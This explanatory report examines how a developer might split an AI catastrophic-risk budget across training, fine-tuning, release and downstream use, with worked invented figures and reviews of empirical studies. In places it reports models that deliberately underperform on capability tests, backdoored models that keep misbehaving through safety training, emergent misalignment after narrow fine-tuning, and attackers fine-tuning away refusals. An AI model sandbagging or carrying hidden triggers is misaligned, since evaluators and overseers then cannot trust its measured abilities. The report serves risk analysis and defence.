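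The first formula allocates risk, and Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the components cause harm independently. They acknowledge that components interact, and say the effects are "absorbed into the component allocation" by whatever rating and calibration procedure the organisation adopts. They call the three-part version a deliberately restricted first approximation, to which others could add interaction terms and more components, such as human oversight.

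That choice can determine which team exceeds its cap. Suppose a hazardous dataset used with a weak model would add 10 units, and a strong model trained without that dataset would also add 10, but the two together would add 50. The organisation has to assign the extra 30. If it assigns all 30 to the model, the dataset's share is 10 and the model's is 40. If it assigns them to the dataset, the shares are reversed, and if it splits them equally, each share is 25. The total is 50 in every case. But if each component has a cap of 30, the model exceeds its cap under the first convention, the dataset exceeds its cap under the second, and neither does under the third.

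Meeting every cap guarantees that a system stays within the total limit, but separate caps are stricter than that limit because a system can exceed one cap while staying within the total. In the same example, the two caps allow 60 units together and the system adds only 50, yet it fails under two of the three conventions. Separate caps let each team check its own figure without waiting for the others, but they will sometimes rule out a system whose total risk is acceptable.

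Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmarks. They illustrate it with numbers they chose for an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY rates each component by the probability that its hidden risk state is above zero, which does not measure the amount of harm. When the assistant answers a question about combining two drugs with unusual confidence and no source, the dataset component is rated 0.977, against a threshold of 0.3, while hardware and the model stay well below their thresholds of 0.2. CENTRY then requires the assistant to check that two approved sources agree before giving a confident answer, and predicts that the dataset rating will fall to 0.02.

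The paper also includes many mathematical guarantees, some about staying within the budget. They depend on conditions such as well-calibrated estimates and effective interventions, which an organisation would have to check for its own system. For example, an exact additive split requires, among other things, that doubling every component's rating doubles the total risk. The two researchers describe this requirement as a modelling assumption.

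CENTRY's components also do not match the stages. Datasets can enter a system during training, during fine-tuning or, as with the medical assistant, through a search tool after release. Three teams could all add to the dataset figure, and a developer could not tell from that figure alone which of them had used up the cap. CENTRY might help a developer find out what is wrong with a system in use, but to hold teams to their shares, the developer would have to divide each component's risk again by stage.

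### The example's provisional split

The invented example takes its provisional split from the lowest-cost method and adds the reserve.

| Invented share | Units | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and internal use | 20 | Research staff |
| Developer fine-tuning | 10 | Fine-tuning team |
| Release and hosted use | 30 | Executives who approve access |
| Downstream modification and use | 20 | Companies that build on the model |
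| Reserve | 20 | No stage |

Testing and internal use of any version of the model now count under training, because the same research staff control the sandboxes and the company's own access. Storing models that the developer refuses to release also counts under training. Fine-tuning has the smallest share, partly because it now covers only the further training itself, and partly because most of the harm a badly fine-tuned model could do would happen after release, when a later team could still prevent it.

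Release gets the largest share because it covers direct use by the public and because further reductions become expensive once the cheap safeguards are in place. The downstream share assumes that the developer hosts the model and can cut off a company that exceeds its part. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the release and downstream shares merge into one share of 50 units.

The split already limits what the training team can do. In the earlier case, if the training team included the hazardous data, the released model would add 45 units. The release share is 30, so the release team would have to tighten access enough to remove at least 15 units, or refuse to release the model.

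## Testing whether the stage contributions add

If every team stays within its share of the provisional split, the reported figures sum to at most 80 units. Whether the model's real risk also stays within 80 units depends on what each figure measures and whether the team could have known that figure when it made its decision.

Developers have said little about this step. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies tend to assess risks one at a time in their frameworks, and often give no method for combining them. The available methods range from weighted sums to models that represent how one risk depends on another. Sums take much less work, so it helps to know when they are safe to use.

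### When a sum is a safe limit

Let Hᵢ be the number of deaths that stage i causes in a year, and E[Hᵢ] its average over all the ways the year might go. If each death counts against only one stage, the average total is:

E[H] = E[H₁] + E[H₂] + E[H₃] + E[H₄]

Expected harms add regardless of how the events depend on one another. Suppose one stage has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 2,000 people, and another has the same chance of an accident that kills 3,000. The expected harm is 2 + 3 = 5 deaths a year, whether the two accidents always happen together or never do.

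The main example limits a chance instead of an average. Let pᵢ be the chance that stage i leads to an event that kills at least 1,000 people in a given year, and let P be the chance of at least one such event from any stage. Then:

P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

Mathematicians call this the union bound. A year with two events counts twice in the sum but only once in P, so the sum can be too high but never too low. If the stages are independent, meaning that an event at one makes an event at another neither more nor less likely, the exact figure is:

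P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

With every stage at its full share, the chances are 20, 10, 30 and 20 in a million, and P is about 79.9977 in a million, which is 0.0023 in a million below their sum of 80. If the events never happen in the same year, P is exactly 80 in a million. If they overlap as much as possible, so that every bad year includes the release event, P is 30 in a million. A regulator who only needs an upper limit can therefore use 80 in a million without knowing how the events depend on each other.

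*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, sets separate upper limits on the error from fine-tuning a model and the error from grounding (tying answers to evidence), then adds them. The thesis describes the sum as valid but weaker than the limit a proper joint analysis would give. In its trial deployment, a compliance assistant with five layers, the sum was somewhat too high but still useful. A tighter limit required assuming that the two kinds of error are independent, which the trial did not support.

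Limits on bad-case losses add less reliably. Value at risk, a common measure in finance, is the smallest loss that has no more than a chosen probability, such as 5%, of being exceeded in a year. Suppose two services each have an independent 4% chance per year of killing 1,000 people. Each has a value at risk of zero at the 5% level, because 96% of years bring no deaths. Together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one disaster, so a regulator who limited each service's value at risk to zero would still allow a joint value at risk of 1,000 deaths. The average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes avoids this problem, because the joint figure never exceeds the sum of the separate ones. In this example, the joint figure is about 1,030 deaths, compared with 800 for each service alone.

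A regulator can also weight the terms of a sum, as *Bounding the Black Box* does for the camera system of an automatic emergency brake. The limits must satisfy Σωᵢδᵢ ≤ δ, where δ is the acceptable failure rate, δᵢ is the limit for one type of failure and ωᵢ is the weight for how often the car is exposed to it. Noise from an ageing sensor is always present, so its weight is 1. If fog were present in 5% of driving hours, its weight would be 0.05. The weighted sum is reliable as long as the figure for fog also covers fog with an ageing sensor. An engineer who tested a new sensor in fog and an old one in clear weather would miss any failure that occurs only when an old sensor is used in fog.

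### A correct sum that comes too late

An AI developer using the union bound must likewise estimate each pᵢ as the risk from that stage given what the other teams actually did. The release figure must describe the risk of releasing this model, with its actual training data and refusals, to its actual users. If the release team assumes a cautiously trained model and receives a dangerous one, the sum of the reported figures is not a valid upper bound on the total risk.

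Once all the decisions are known, a developer can always make the contributions add by recording the risk before and after each decision. But as with the two delivery drivers, it may still be impossible to divide the total into separate contributions in advance.

### Two choices that each fit their share

The next invented case shows how large the difference can be. The training team can remove hazardous biological knowledge from the training data or leave it in, and the release team can keep the model on the company's servers or publish its weights. All other decisions stay fixed. The figures are units of risk above the level without AI.

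| Invented total risk | Weights kept private | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge removed | 10 | 15 |
| Hazardous knowledge left in | 20 | 140 |

The pattern is plausible. While the model stays on the company's servers, staff can screen requests and close suspicious accounts, so the knowledge adds little risk. If the model lacks the knowledge, publishing its weights gives attackers little they can use. If the model has the knowledge and its weights are published, an attacker can remove its refusals and get its help without anyone monitoring the requests.

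Each choice on its own appears to fit within its share of the budget. Leaving the knowledge in adds 10 units, against a training share of 20. Publishing the weights adds 5, against a combined share of 50 for release and downstream use. If the contributions added, the total would be 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. The actual total is 140, which exceeds the budget of 100.

The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction. If R is the total risk, then:

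interaction = R(both) − R(knowledge only) − R(weights only) + R(neither)

= 140 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 115

The 20-unit reserve would cover less than a fifth of that. The union bound still holds, because a correct release figure would have included the effect of the hazardous knowledge. Each team mistakenly estimated its own contribution as if the other would make the safer choice.

The same mistake can undermine trades between teams. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an operator may accept a new risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Suppose the training team leaves the knowledge in and offsets its 10 units with a 10-unit reduction in fine-tuning. The trade balances while the weights stay private. If the release team later publishes the weights, the knowledge accounts for 125 units, of which the earlier reduction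 offsets only 10.

A monitoring model could also detect an interaction too late. In Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY system, each component's estimated risk depends on its own past, the AI system's observed behaviour and any interventions, but not directly on the risk of the other components. Such a model would mostly detect an interaction from behaviour that had already occurred, and by then nobody could recall the published weights.

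### Who caused the extra 130 units?

With both choices, the risk is 130 units higher than with neither. Each team's share of that increase depends on whose choice the developer counts first. If training comes first, the knowledge raises the risk from 10 to 20, and publication then raises it from 20 to 140. If release comes first, publication raises it from 10 to 15, and the knowledge then raises it from 15 to 140.

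| Invented attribution | Training | Release | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training counted first | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Release counted first | 125 | 5 | 130 |
| Average of the two orders | 67.5 | 62.5 | 130 |

The first row follows the order in which the teams decide, and it is closest to the rule of charging each harm to the last stage that could have prevented it. That order doesn't make the release team more responsible, because the combination needed both choices.

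The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. With more than two choices, an analyst lists every possible order, records how much each choice adds to those before it, and averages each choice's additions over all the orders. Three choices have 6 orders and four have 24. The averages always sum to the total, and two choices that contribute equally get equal amounts. These properties make the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide responsibility, or perhaps the cost of reducing the risk.

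The two Shapley values don't provide a safe limit. To calculate them, the analyst needs all four totals in the first table, including the 140 that the shares were supposed to prevent. Until someone has estimated that figure, the method can't give the training team a limit.

Shapley values also don't predict how much the risk would fall if someone removed one contribution. Removing the hazardous knowledge would lower the risk by 125 units, from 140 to 15, although its Shapley value is 67.5. Here the Shapley value understates the reduction, which is the safer error, but it can also overstate it. Suppose attackers can get the same help from a hosted service or from published weights, and the risk is 10 units with neither route open and 110 with either or both. Each route has a Shapley value of 50, but closing only one would not lower the risk at all, because attackers would use the other.

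The Delegation Risk Framework claims that Shapley values and its finance formula (size times the rate at which risk rises with size) ensure that component budgets "sum correctly" to the system's total. Shapley values do this when the total is already known. The finance formula also requires that doubling every component doubles the total risk, which CENTRY assumes. If the risk is the product of two factors, x × y, doubling both quadruples it. The formula then assigns the full amount xy to each factor, so the contributions sum to twice the actual risk. The framework's site acknowledges that AI would need new risk measures that meet this condition.

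### Factors that multiply

Estimates of misuse often multiply factors together, because an attacker usually has to complete several steps. Murray and colleagues' method for cyberattacks does this, as does the earlier hypothetical attack estimate. In that estimate, language models led more groups to attempt an attack and made two of the steps easier. The next table separates those three changes.

| Invented change, made alone | Risk rises from 40 units to | Increase | Multiplies risk by |
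|---|---|---|---|
| More groups | 48 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Easier second step | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Easier third step | 50 | 10 | 1.25 |
| All three together | 120 | 80 | 3 |

The separate increases sum to 58 units, but the three changes together add 80. The extra 22 units come only from multiplying the changes, none of which is large and no two of which interact in any special way. Teams at different stages can easily produce this pattern, for example if training makes a step easier and release gives more groups access.

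Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so some analysts divide the logarithm of the increase instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates Shapley values this way. If the risk is a pure product of factors, the order in which they change makes no difference, and each factor's value is the logarithm of the number it multiplies the risk by. In the invented attack, the easier second step gets 63% of the increase, the easier third step 20% and the additional groups 17%.

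The researchers applied the method to nine attack scenarios and found that no single factor contributed most in all of them. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. They call their results illustrative, and many of the estimates came from language models simulating experts, so the ranking deserves less weight than the method.

Taking logarithms does not make the contributions add in the case of the hazardous knowledge and the published weights. The knowledge alone doubles the risk and publication alone multiplies it by 1.5, so multiplication predicts 30 units, which is only slightly closer to 140 than the 25 units predicted by addition. The analyst's choice of scale also changes the division of responsibility. Logarithmic Shapley values would assign about 72 of the 130 units to training and 58 to release, whereas the ordinary ones assigned 67.5 and 62.5.

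### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying failure rates can make two safeguards look more effective than they are, because a single cause can defeat both. If each fails once in 100 times, both fail together once in 10,000 times only if their failures are independent. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines a common-cause failure as multiple failures due to a shared cause, and warns that such failures can undo the benefit of a second safeguard.

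*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, separates the shared cause from the rest. Let c be the chance that a common cause defeats both safeguards, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each fails for its own reasons when no common cause is present. The chance that both fail is then:

c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from the shared cause, then c is 0.001, and q₁ and q₂ are each about 0.009. The chance that both safeguards fail is then about 0.00108, or 1 in 925, almost 11 times what it would be if they failed independently. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of these joint failures. Halving both q₁ and q₂ would lower the chance only to about 1 in 980, so improving each safeguard separately would achieve very little.

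An error of this size could use up the example's whole budget. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone makes an attempt that would kill at least 1,000 people if both safeguards failed. The risk is 10 units if the safeguards fail independently, well within the release share of 30, but 108 units with the shared cause.

When any one of several events would be a disaster, adding their chances gives an upper limit on the chance of disaster, whether or not the events are independent. But if a disaster requires several safeguards to fail, multiplying their failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent, and a shared cause makes the product too low. If a release team multiplied the rates despite a shared cause, its figure would be too low, and adding it correctly to the other teams' figures would not correct the error.

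Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in 10 billion if they were independent. If they always failed together, the chance would still be 10%, worse than relying on a single method that fails 1% of the time. They compared seven methods, including training on human feedback and having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that many of the conditions affect several methods, although the methods differ noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical, so a developer can use it to help find shared causes but can't get a value for c from it.

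Software experiments provide better evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial overlap in the programs' failures. A developer that uses one model to write a safeguard and a similar model to check it should probably expect the two models to share mistakes too.

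Nuclear engineers can estimate these shared failures from records. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the industry's failure reports for common-cause events, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published guidance on using those events to make estimates. The NRC has found that when a shortcoming at a plant is serious, a greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the reason. AI developers have no comparable records, so assuming that a tenth of failures share a cause is at best a starting point.

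### When the sum is too high

Adding can also overstate the risk, most obviously when two stages offer the same attacker alternative routes to one attack. In the case where a hosted service and published weights gave the same help, each route alone added 100 units to a base of 10. Adding both contributions to the base gives 210, but the risk with both routes open was 110.

Murray and colleagues distinguish routes that an attacker can try in parallel from a "CHOICE", where taking one route rules out the others. For example, a spy copying data might send it out through a disguised internet connection or have an insider carry it out on a USB drive, but trying both could expose the operation. Suppose a group has the resources for only one attempt, and its chance of success is 30 in a million through the hosted service or 20 in a million through published weights (both numbers are invented). Adding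 these gives 50 in a million, but if the group chooses the service 60% of the time and the weights otherwise, its real chance is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 in a million.

Routes can also share a step. Suppose two routes both begin with a break-in that succeeds 10% of the time, after which one works 20% of the time and the other 30%. Treating the routes as separate gives chances of 2% and 3%, which add to 5%. But if the break-in fails, both routes fail, so the correct figure is 10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 4.4%. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps once instead of combining the routes' separate totals.

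Overstating the risk won't breach the limit, but it might lead a regulator to reject a model that was within it, or a developer to spend its safety money on closing a route that adds little risk while another remains open.

### How to run the test

A developer can test whether keeping each stage within its share keeps the total within the limit by comparing combinations of choices, including estimates for several changes made together. For each stage, it compares the option it plans to use with a more cautious alternative. Two options at each of four stages give 16 combinations. If that is too many, it could start with 12: the all-cautious version, the four with one planned option, the six with two, and the full plan. The full plan matters most because it is what the public will face.

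The estimates should all use the same baseline, period and definition of harm. Staff can test some combinations before release, for example by fine-tuning a private copy of the model the way an attacker would if the weights were public. Banerjee and Raju suggest using controlled experiments, incident investigations and studies that remove one component at a time to gather evidence linking behaviour to its causes. Removing one component at a time would have revealed the 140 units only if the starting point already included both dangerous choices, so the developer also has to change more than one stage at a time.

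The developer next compares the joint risk estimate for each combination with the predicted risk, which is the risk of the all-cautious version plus the separate increase from each planned option. In the two-choice case, the prediction was 25 and the joint estimate was 140, so the shares failed the test. A gap of 3 units would fit easily within the reserve. The result covers only the options the developer tried, so a new access policy or fine-tuning method requires another comparison.

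A small gap may also reflect poor measurement. Calculating the interaction between two choices takes four estimates. If each has an independent error of about 10 units, the interaction has an error of about 20, the size of the whole reserve. An interaction of 115 would be obvious, but one of 25 could go undetected and still exhaust the reserve. Apart from the shortage of data, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that the dependence between the steps of a scenario is hard to model. Finding no interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for choices as hard to reverse as publishing weights.

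Last, the developer looks for shared causes that could make several safeguards fail together. They list what each safeguard relies on, such as the base model, the training data, the staff who maintain it and the system that stores its logs, and ask which other safeguards would fail if one of these did. Nuclear engineers start similarly, by grouping components with the same manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. The grouping needs care, because two filters made by the same company don't necessarily share their most important weaknesses, and the NRC has found that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can also exaggerate the danger.

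The search should cover the estimates as well as the safeguards. Murray and colleagues warn of under-elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, either because they make too little effort or because the model deliberately performs badly. In their method, one such error would lower the estimates in every scenario, and they expect it to affect the results more than any other quantity. Suppose all four teams in the invented example rely on the same capability test, and it makes every stage look half as dangerous as it is. They report 20, 10, 30 and 20 units, so each stage appears to stay within its share and the total appears to be 80, when it is actually 160.

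## Evidence that training, fine-tuning and release affect one another

In the invented two-choice case, training on hazardous data and publishing the weights together added 115 units more than the sum of their separate effects. Experiments on real models can show whether choices combine in this way, but they measure test scores and behaviour, not the chance of a disaster.

To measure an interaction between two changes in the strict sense, researchers have to test four versions of a model: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. Many experiments leave out one of the four. These experiments can still show that one stage alters the effect of another, but not how far off the sum of separate estimates would be.

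### Filtered training data and later training

The most direct evidence comes from filtering hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, the researchers first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They then asked all the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models got 34% to 35%, while random guessing would score 25%. Filtering did not noticeably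 lower scores on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects, as someone who had downloaded the weights might do. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models protected only after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous subjects. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on those subjects.

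That difference affects how well a limit can be divided into separate shares. If a model were protected only by circuit breaking, a downstream company could accidentally restore the hazardous knowledge through fine-tuning that didn't look risky. The same fine-tuning would probably leave a filtered model's protection intact, so the developer could estimate its own contribution to the risk and the company's more or less separately.

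Filtering did not stop a model from using information that someone gave it. When O'Brien and colleagues provided a scientific abstract containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering made a much larger difference when they tested the models without the abstract, so this is an interaction in the strict sense. Knowledge in the weights and the abstract together improve performance by less than the sum of their separate effects, because either can supply the answer. The researchers also point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much.

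Combining filtering with circuit breaking covered both weaknesses, but only one at a time.

| Protection | Further training on the removed subjects | Answer supplied in a document | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Largely held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Largely held | Held | Failed |

The bottom row resembles the invented case of 140 units. Each downstream change alone had little effect on the doubly protected model, but the two together defeated its protections.

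### How long filtering lasts

Ten thousand steps is more than earlier protections withstood, but a determined attacker could afford many more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain. The fairly harmless dataset they used cost its makers over $200,000, including related datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would require more expertise. Nobody has measured how much the quality of that material matters.

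The invented two-choice case put the total at only 15 units for a published model without the hazardous knowledge. That figure would be higher if attackers could put the knowledge back. The next table keeps the other three invented totals, which were 10 units with neither the knowledge nor publication, 20 with the knowledge alone and 140 with both.

| Invented total with the knowledge removed and the weights published | Added by publishing alone | Interaction |
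|---|---|---|
| 15 (attackers cannot restore the knowledge) | 5 | 115 |
| 75 (some can) | 65 | 55 |
| 140 (restoring it is easy) | 130 | −10 |

A small interaction can accompany a very large risk. When the filtered knowledge is easy to restore, the interaction almost disappears, but only because filtering no longer protects anyone. The release team would then find from its own estimate that publishing adds 130 units, far more than the combined share of 50 for release and downstream use.

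Later studies disagree about how durable filtering will be in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual medical tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document removal. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing unlearning, a method that suppresses knowledge a model has already acquired.

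Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them, and the gap widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Further training on the missing proteins closed the gap for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The study compared these retrained models with unfiltered models that had no extra training. Measuring the interaction between filtering and extra training would also require an unfiltered model with the same extra training. That model would already have learned from the same proteins, so the extra training would probably have added little, and the interaction would be about as large as the original effect of filtering.

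Both studies found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. But as models grew, Rathi and Radford needed a smaller fraction of the original training to undo the effect of filtering, while Maiwald and colleagues mostly needed a larger fraction. A developer whose model is hundreds of times larger than those studied therefore can't tell from these results how much protection filtering would still provide after release.

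Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. At one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Twenty times a very small amount of text may still be practical to train on, but the result shows that a training team can change how much risk a later release adds.

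The release team may not be able to detect that change by testing the model it receives. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that even complete filtering does not determine how easily later training can teach the missing material. In its experiments, rescaling some of a model's weights slowed later learning without changing the model's behaviour at release. Two models with identical release test results could therefore pose different risks once their weights are public.

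### Filtering and later safety training

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data may make it easier or harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject, depending on how the data is filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models in the same way to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

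The refusal training was the same each time, but its interaction with the filter was helpful in one case and harmful in the other, so its effect depended on the earlier choice of filter. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal was easy to learn where the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Their filtered models were worse at telling one medical specialty from another, so refusal training might work less well for a developer who wants refusals in only part of a filtered field.

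Filtering bad behaviour out of training data has produced less encouraging results than filtering out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe two 2025 studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to toxic language to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. If they are right, a training team that filters its data could make the fine-tuning team's work easier for one harm and harder for another.

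### Narrow fine-tuning and general behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. According to Dung and Mai's summary, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas. A fine-tuning team that checked only the code would have missed most of the harm.

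That result shows that fine-tuning can have wide effects. It also interacts with earlier training if the same fine-tuning data affects different models differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then calculated the difference between the two versions' alignment scores (ratings of how well the model behaved). Eleven models had two runs with different random starting points. Harm from the insecure code appeared in both runs for two models, in only one run for three, and in neither for six. The table gives some of the results.

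| Model | Alignment lost, first run | Alignment lost, second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (could be chance) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (could be chance) | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 (could be chance) | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 (could be chance) | 0.18 (could be chance) |

The difference between two rows shows how much the effect of the fine-tuning data depends on the choice of model. Between DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that difference is 2.84 points in the first run and 4.24 in the second, larger than the whole effect on any other model in the table. The models differ in size, data, design and previous fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which earlier decision was responsible. Earlier fine-tuning had no consistent effect. The "Base" version of DeepSeek,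 which didn't have it, lost less alignment than the finished version, while the Base version of Qwen3-30B lost slightly more.

A fine-tuning team that tested this dataset on a small model before using it on a large one would miss the harm. The data caused no detectable harm in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 it caused the largest harm in the study.

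*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with several fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much fine-tuning changed its behaviour. Two of the newest models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, and Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001 on average. The paper suggests that Qwen3.8's unusual design might explain its resistance. It also notes that fine-tuning made all eight models less coherent, so some of the apparent change in behaviour may reflect lost ability.

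Early training seems to leave signs that a fine-tuning team could use. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. If the method works on other models, a team could estimate part of the interaction between training and fine-tuning before using any of its share of the limit.

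### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats and answered in the teacher's playful style.

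Harmful traits can pass between models in the same way. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave, and then had it produce number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a student model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

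Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from a teacher model to a student mainly when both had been fine-tuned from the same base model. This is an interaction between the data and the base model, because neither has the effect alone. The same file of numbers could harm one company's model but not another's. A fine-tuning team therefore can't work out its contribution to the total risk by inspecting the data, and also needs to know which model produced it.

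Researchers still disagree about how widely the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while another group found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check that explanation on the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable. If the explanation is correct, the risk depends on the combination of base model, data source and fine-tuning method.

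### Releasing a model that others can change

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most a skilled and well-funded attacker could get from it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Wallace and colleagues criticized earlier open releases for relying on tests of how often the released version refused unsafe requests, because attackers can change that version.

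The modified gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, the modified gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed three open models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was available. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

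The study illustrates why a release estimate has to include later changes. On one biology test, the unmodified model scored zero because it refused to answer. A release team that accepted that score would have counted the refusals added in fine-tuning as a lasting reduction in risk, even though anyone with the weights could train them away. The study shows that releasing the weights can cancel an earlier safeguard, but it was not designed to measure an interaction across all four versions.

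Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss mainly with existing models, so their conclusion doesn't show how much it adds over having no AI. They left the other open models unmodified, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss adds beyond them. The result applies to one model in 2025, and a more capable open model would need its own estimate.

### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai's comparison of seven safety methods suggests that three inexpensive ones are the most likely to fail together: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker AI system to supervise a stronger one. They judge that these three share five of the seven conditions that could make them fail, including emergent misalignment. All three adjust a model after the same kind of initial training, so a problem that begins in that training can affect all of them.

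Dung and Mai find less overlap between the weaknesses of AI debate and those of representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only weakness that clearly affects both is that a model may draw the wrong general lesson from its safety training. They see the combination as promising, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice in a leading model.

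The comparison is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other controls that developers use after training, so it is more informative about overlap within fine-tuning than about overlap between fine-tuning and release. Dung and Mai do cite one relevant experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when a request contained a particular trigger. Three standard safety methods could fail to remove the backdoor, even when used together.

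*Deep Ignorance* provides the closest test of safeguards from different stages. Filtering and circuit breaking had largely different weaknesses, so combining them helped against each downstream change alone. Both failed when the two changes were made together, because each change defeated a different safeguard. Safeguards can therefore fail together without a shared cause, and looking only for shared causes would miss some joint failures.

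### Where stages had little effect on one another

Several results support estimating each stage separately. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data did not regain biological knowledge after further training on ordinary text, so a team fine-tuning on unrelated material could reasonably assume that the filter's protection would not change. The test used only one collection of encyclopedia text, and fine-tuning on general biology might have had a different effect.

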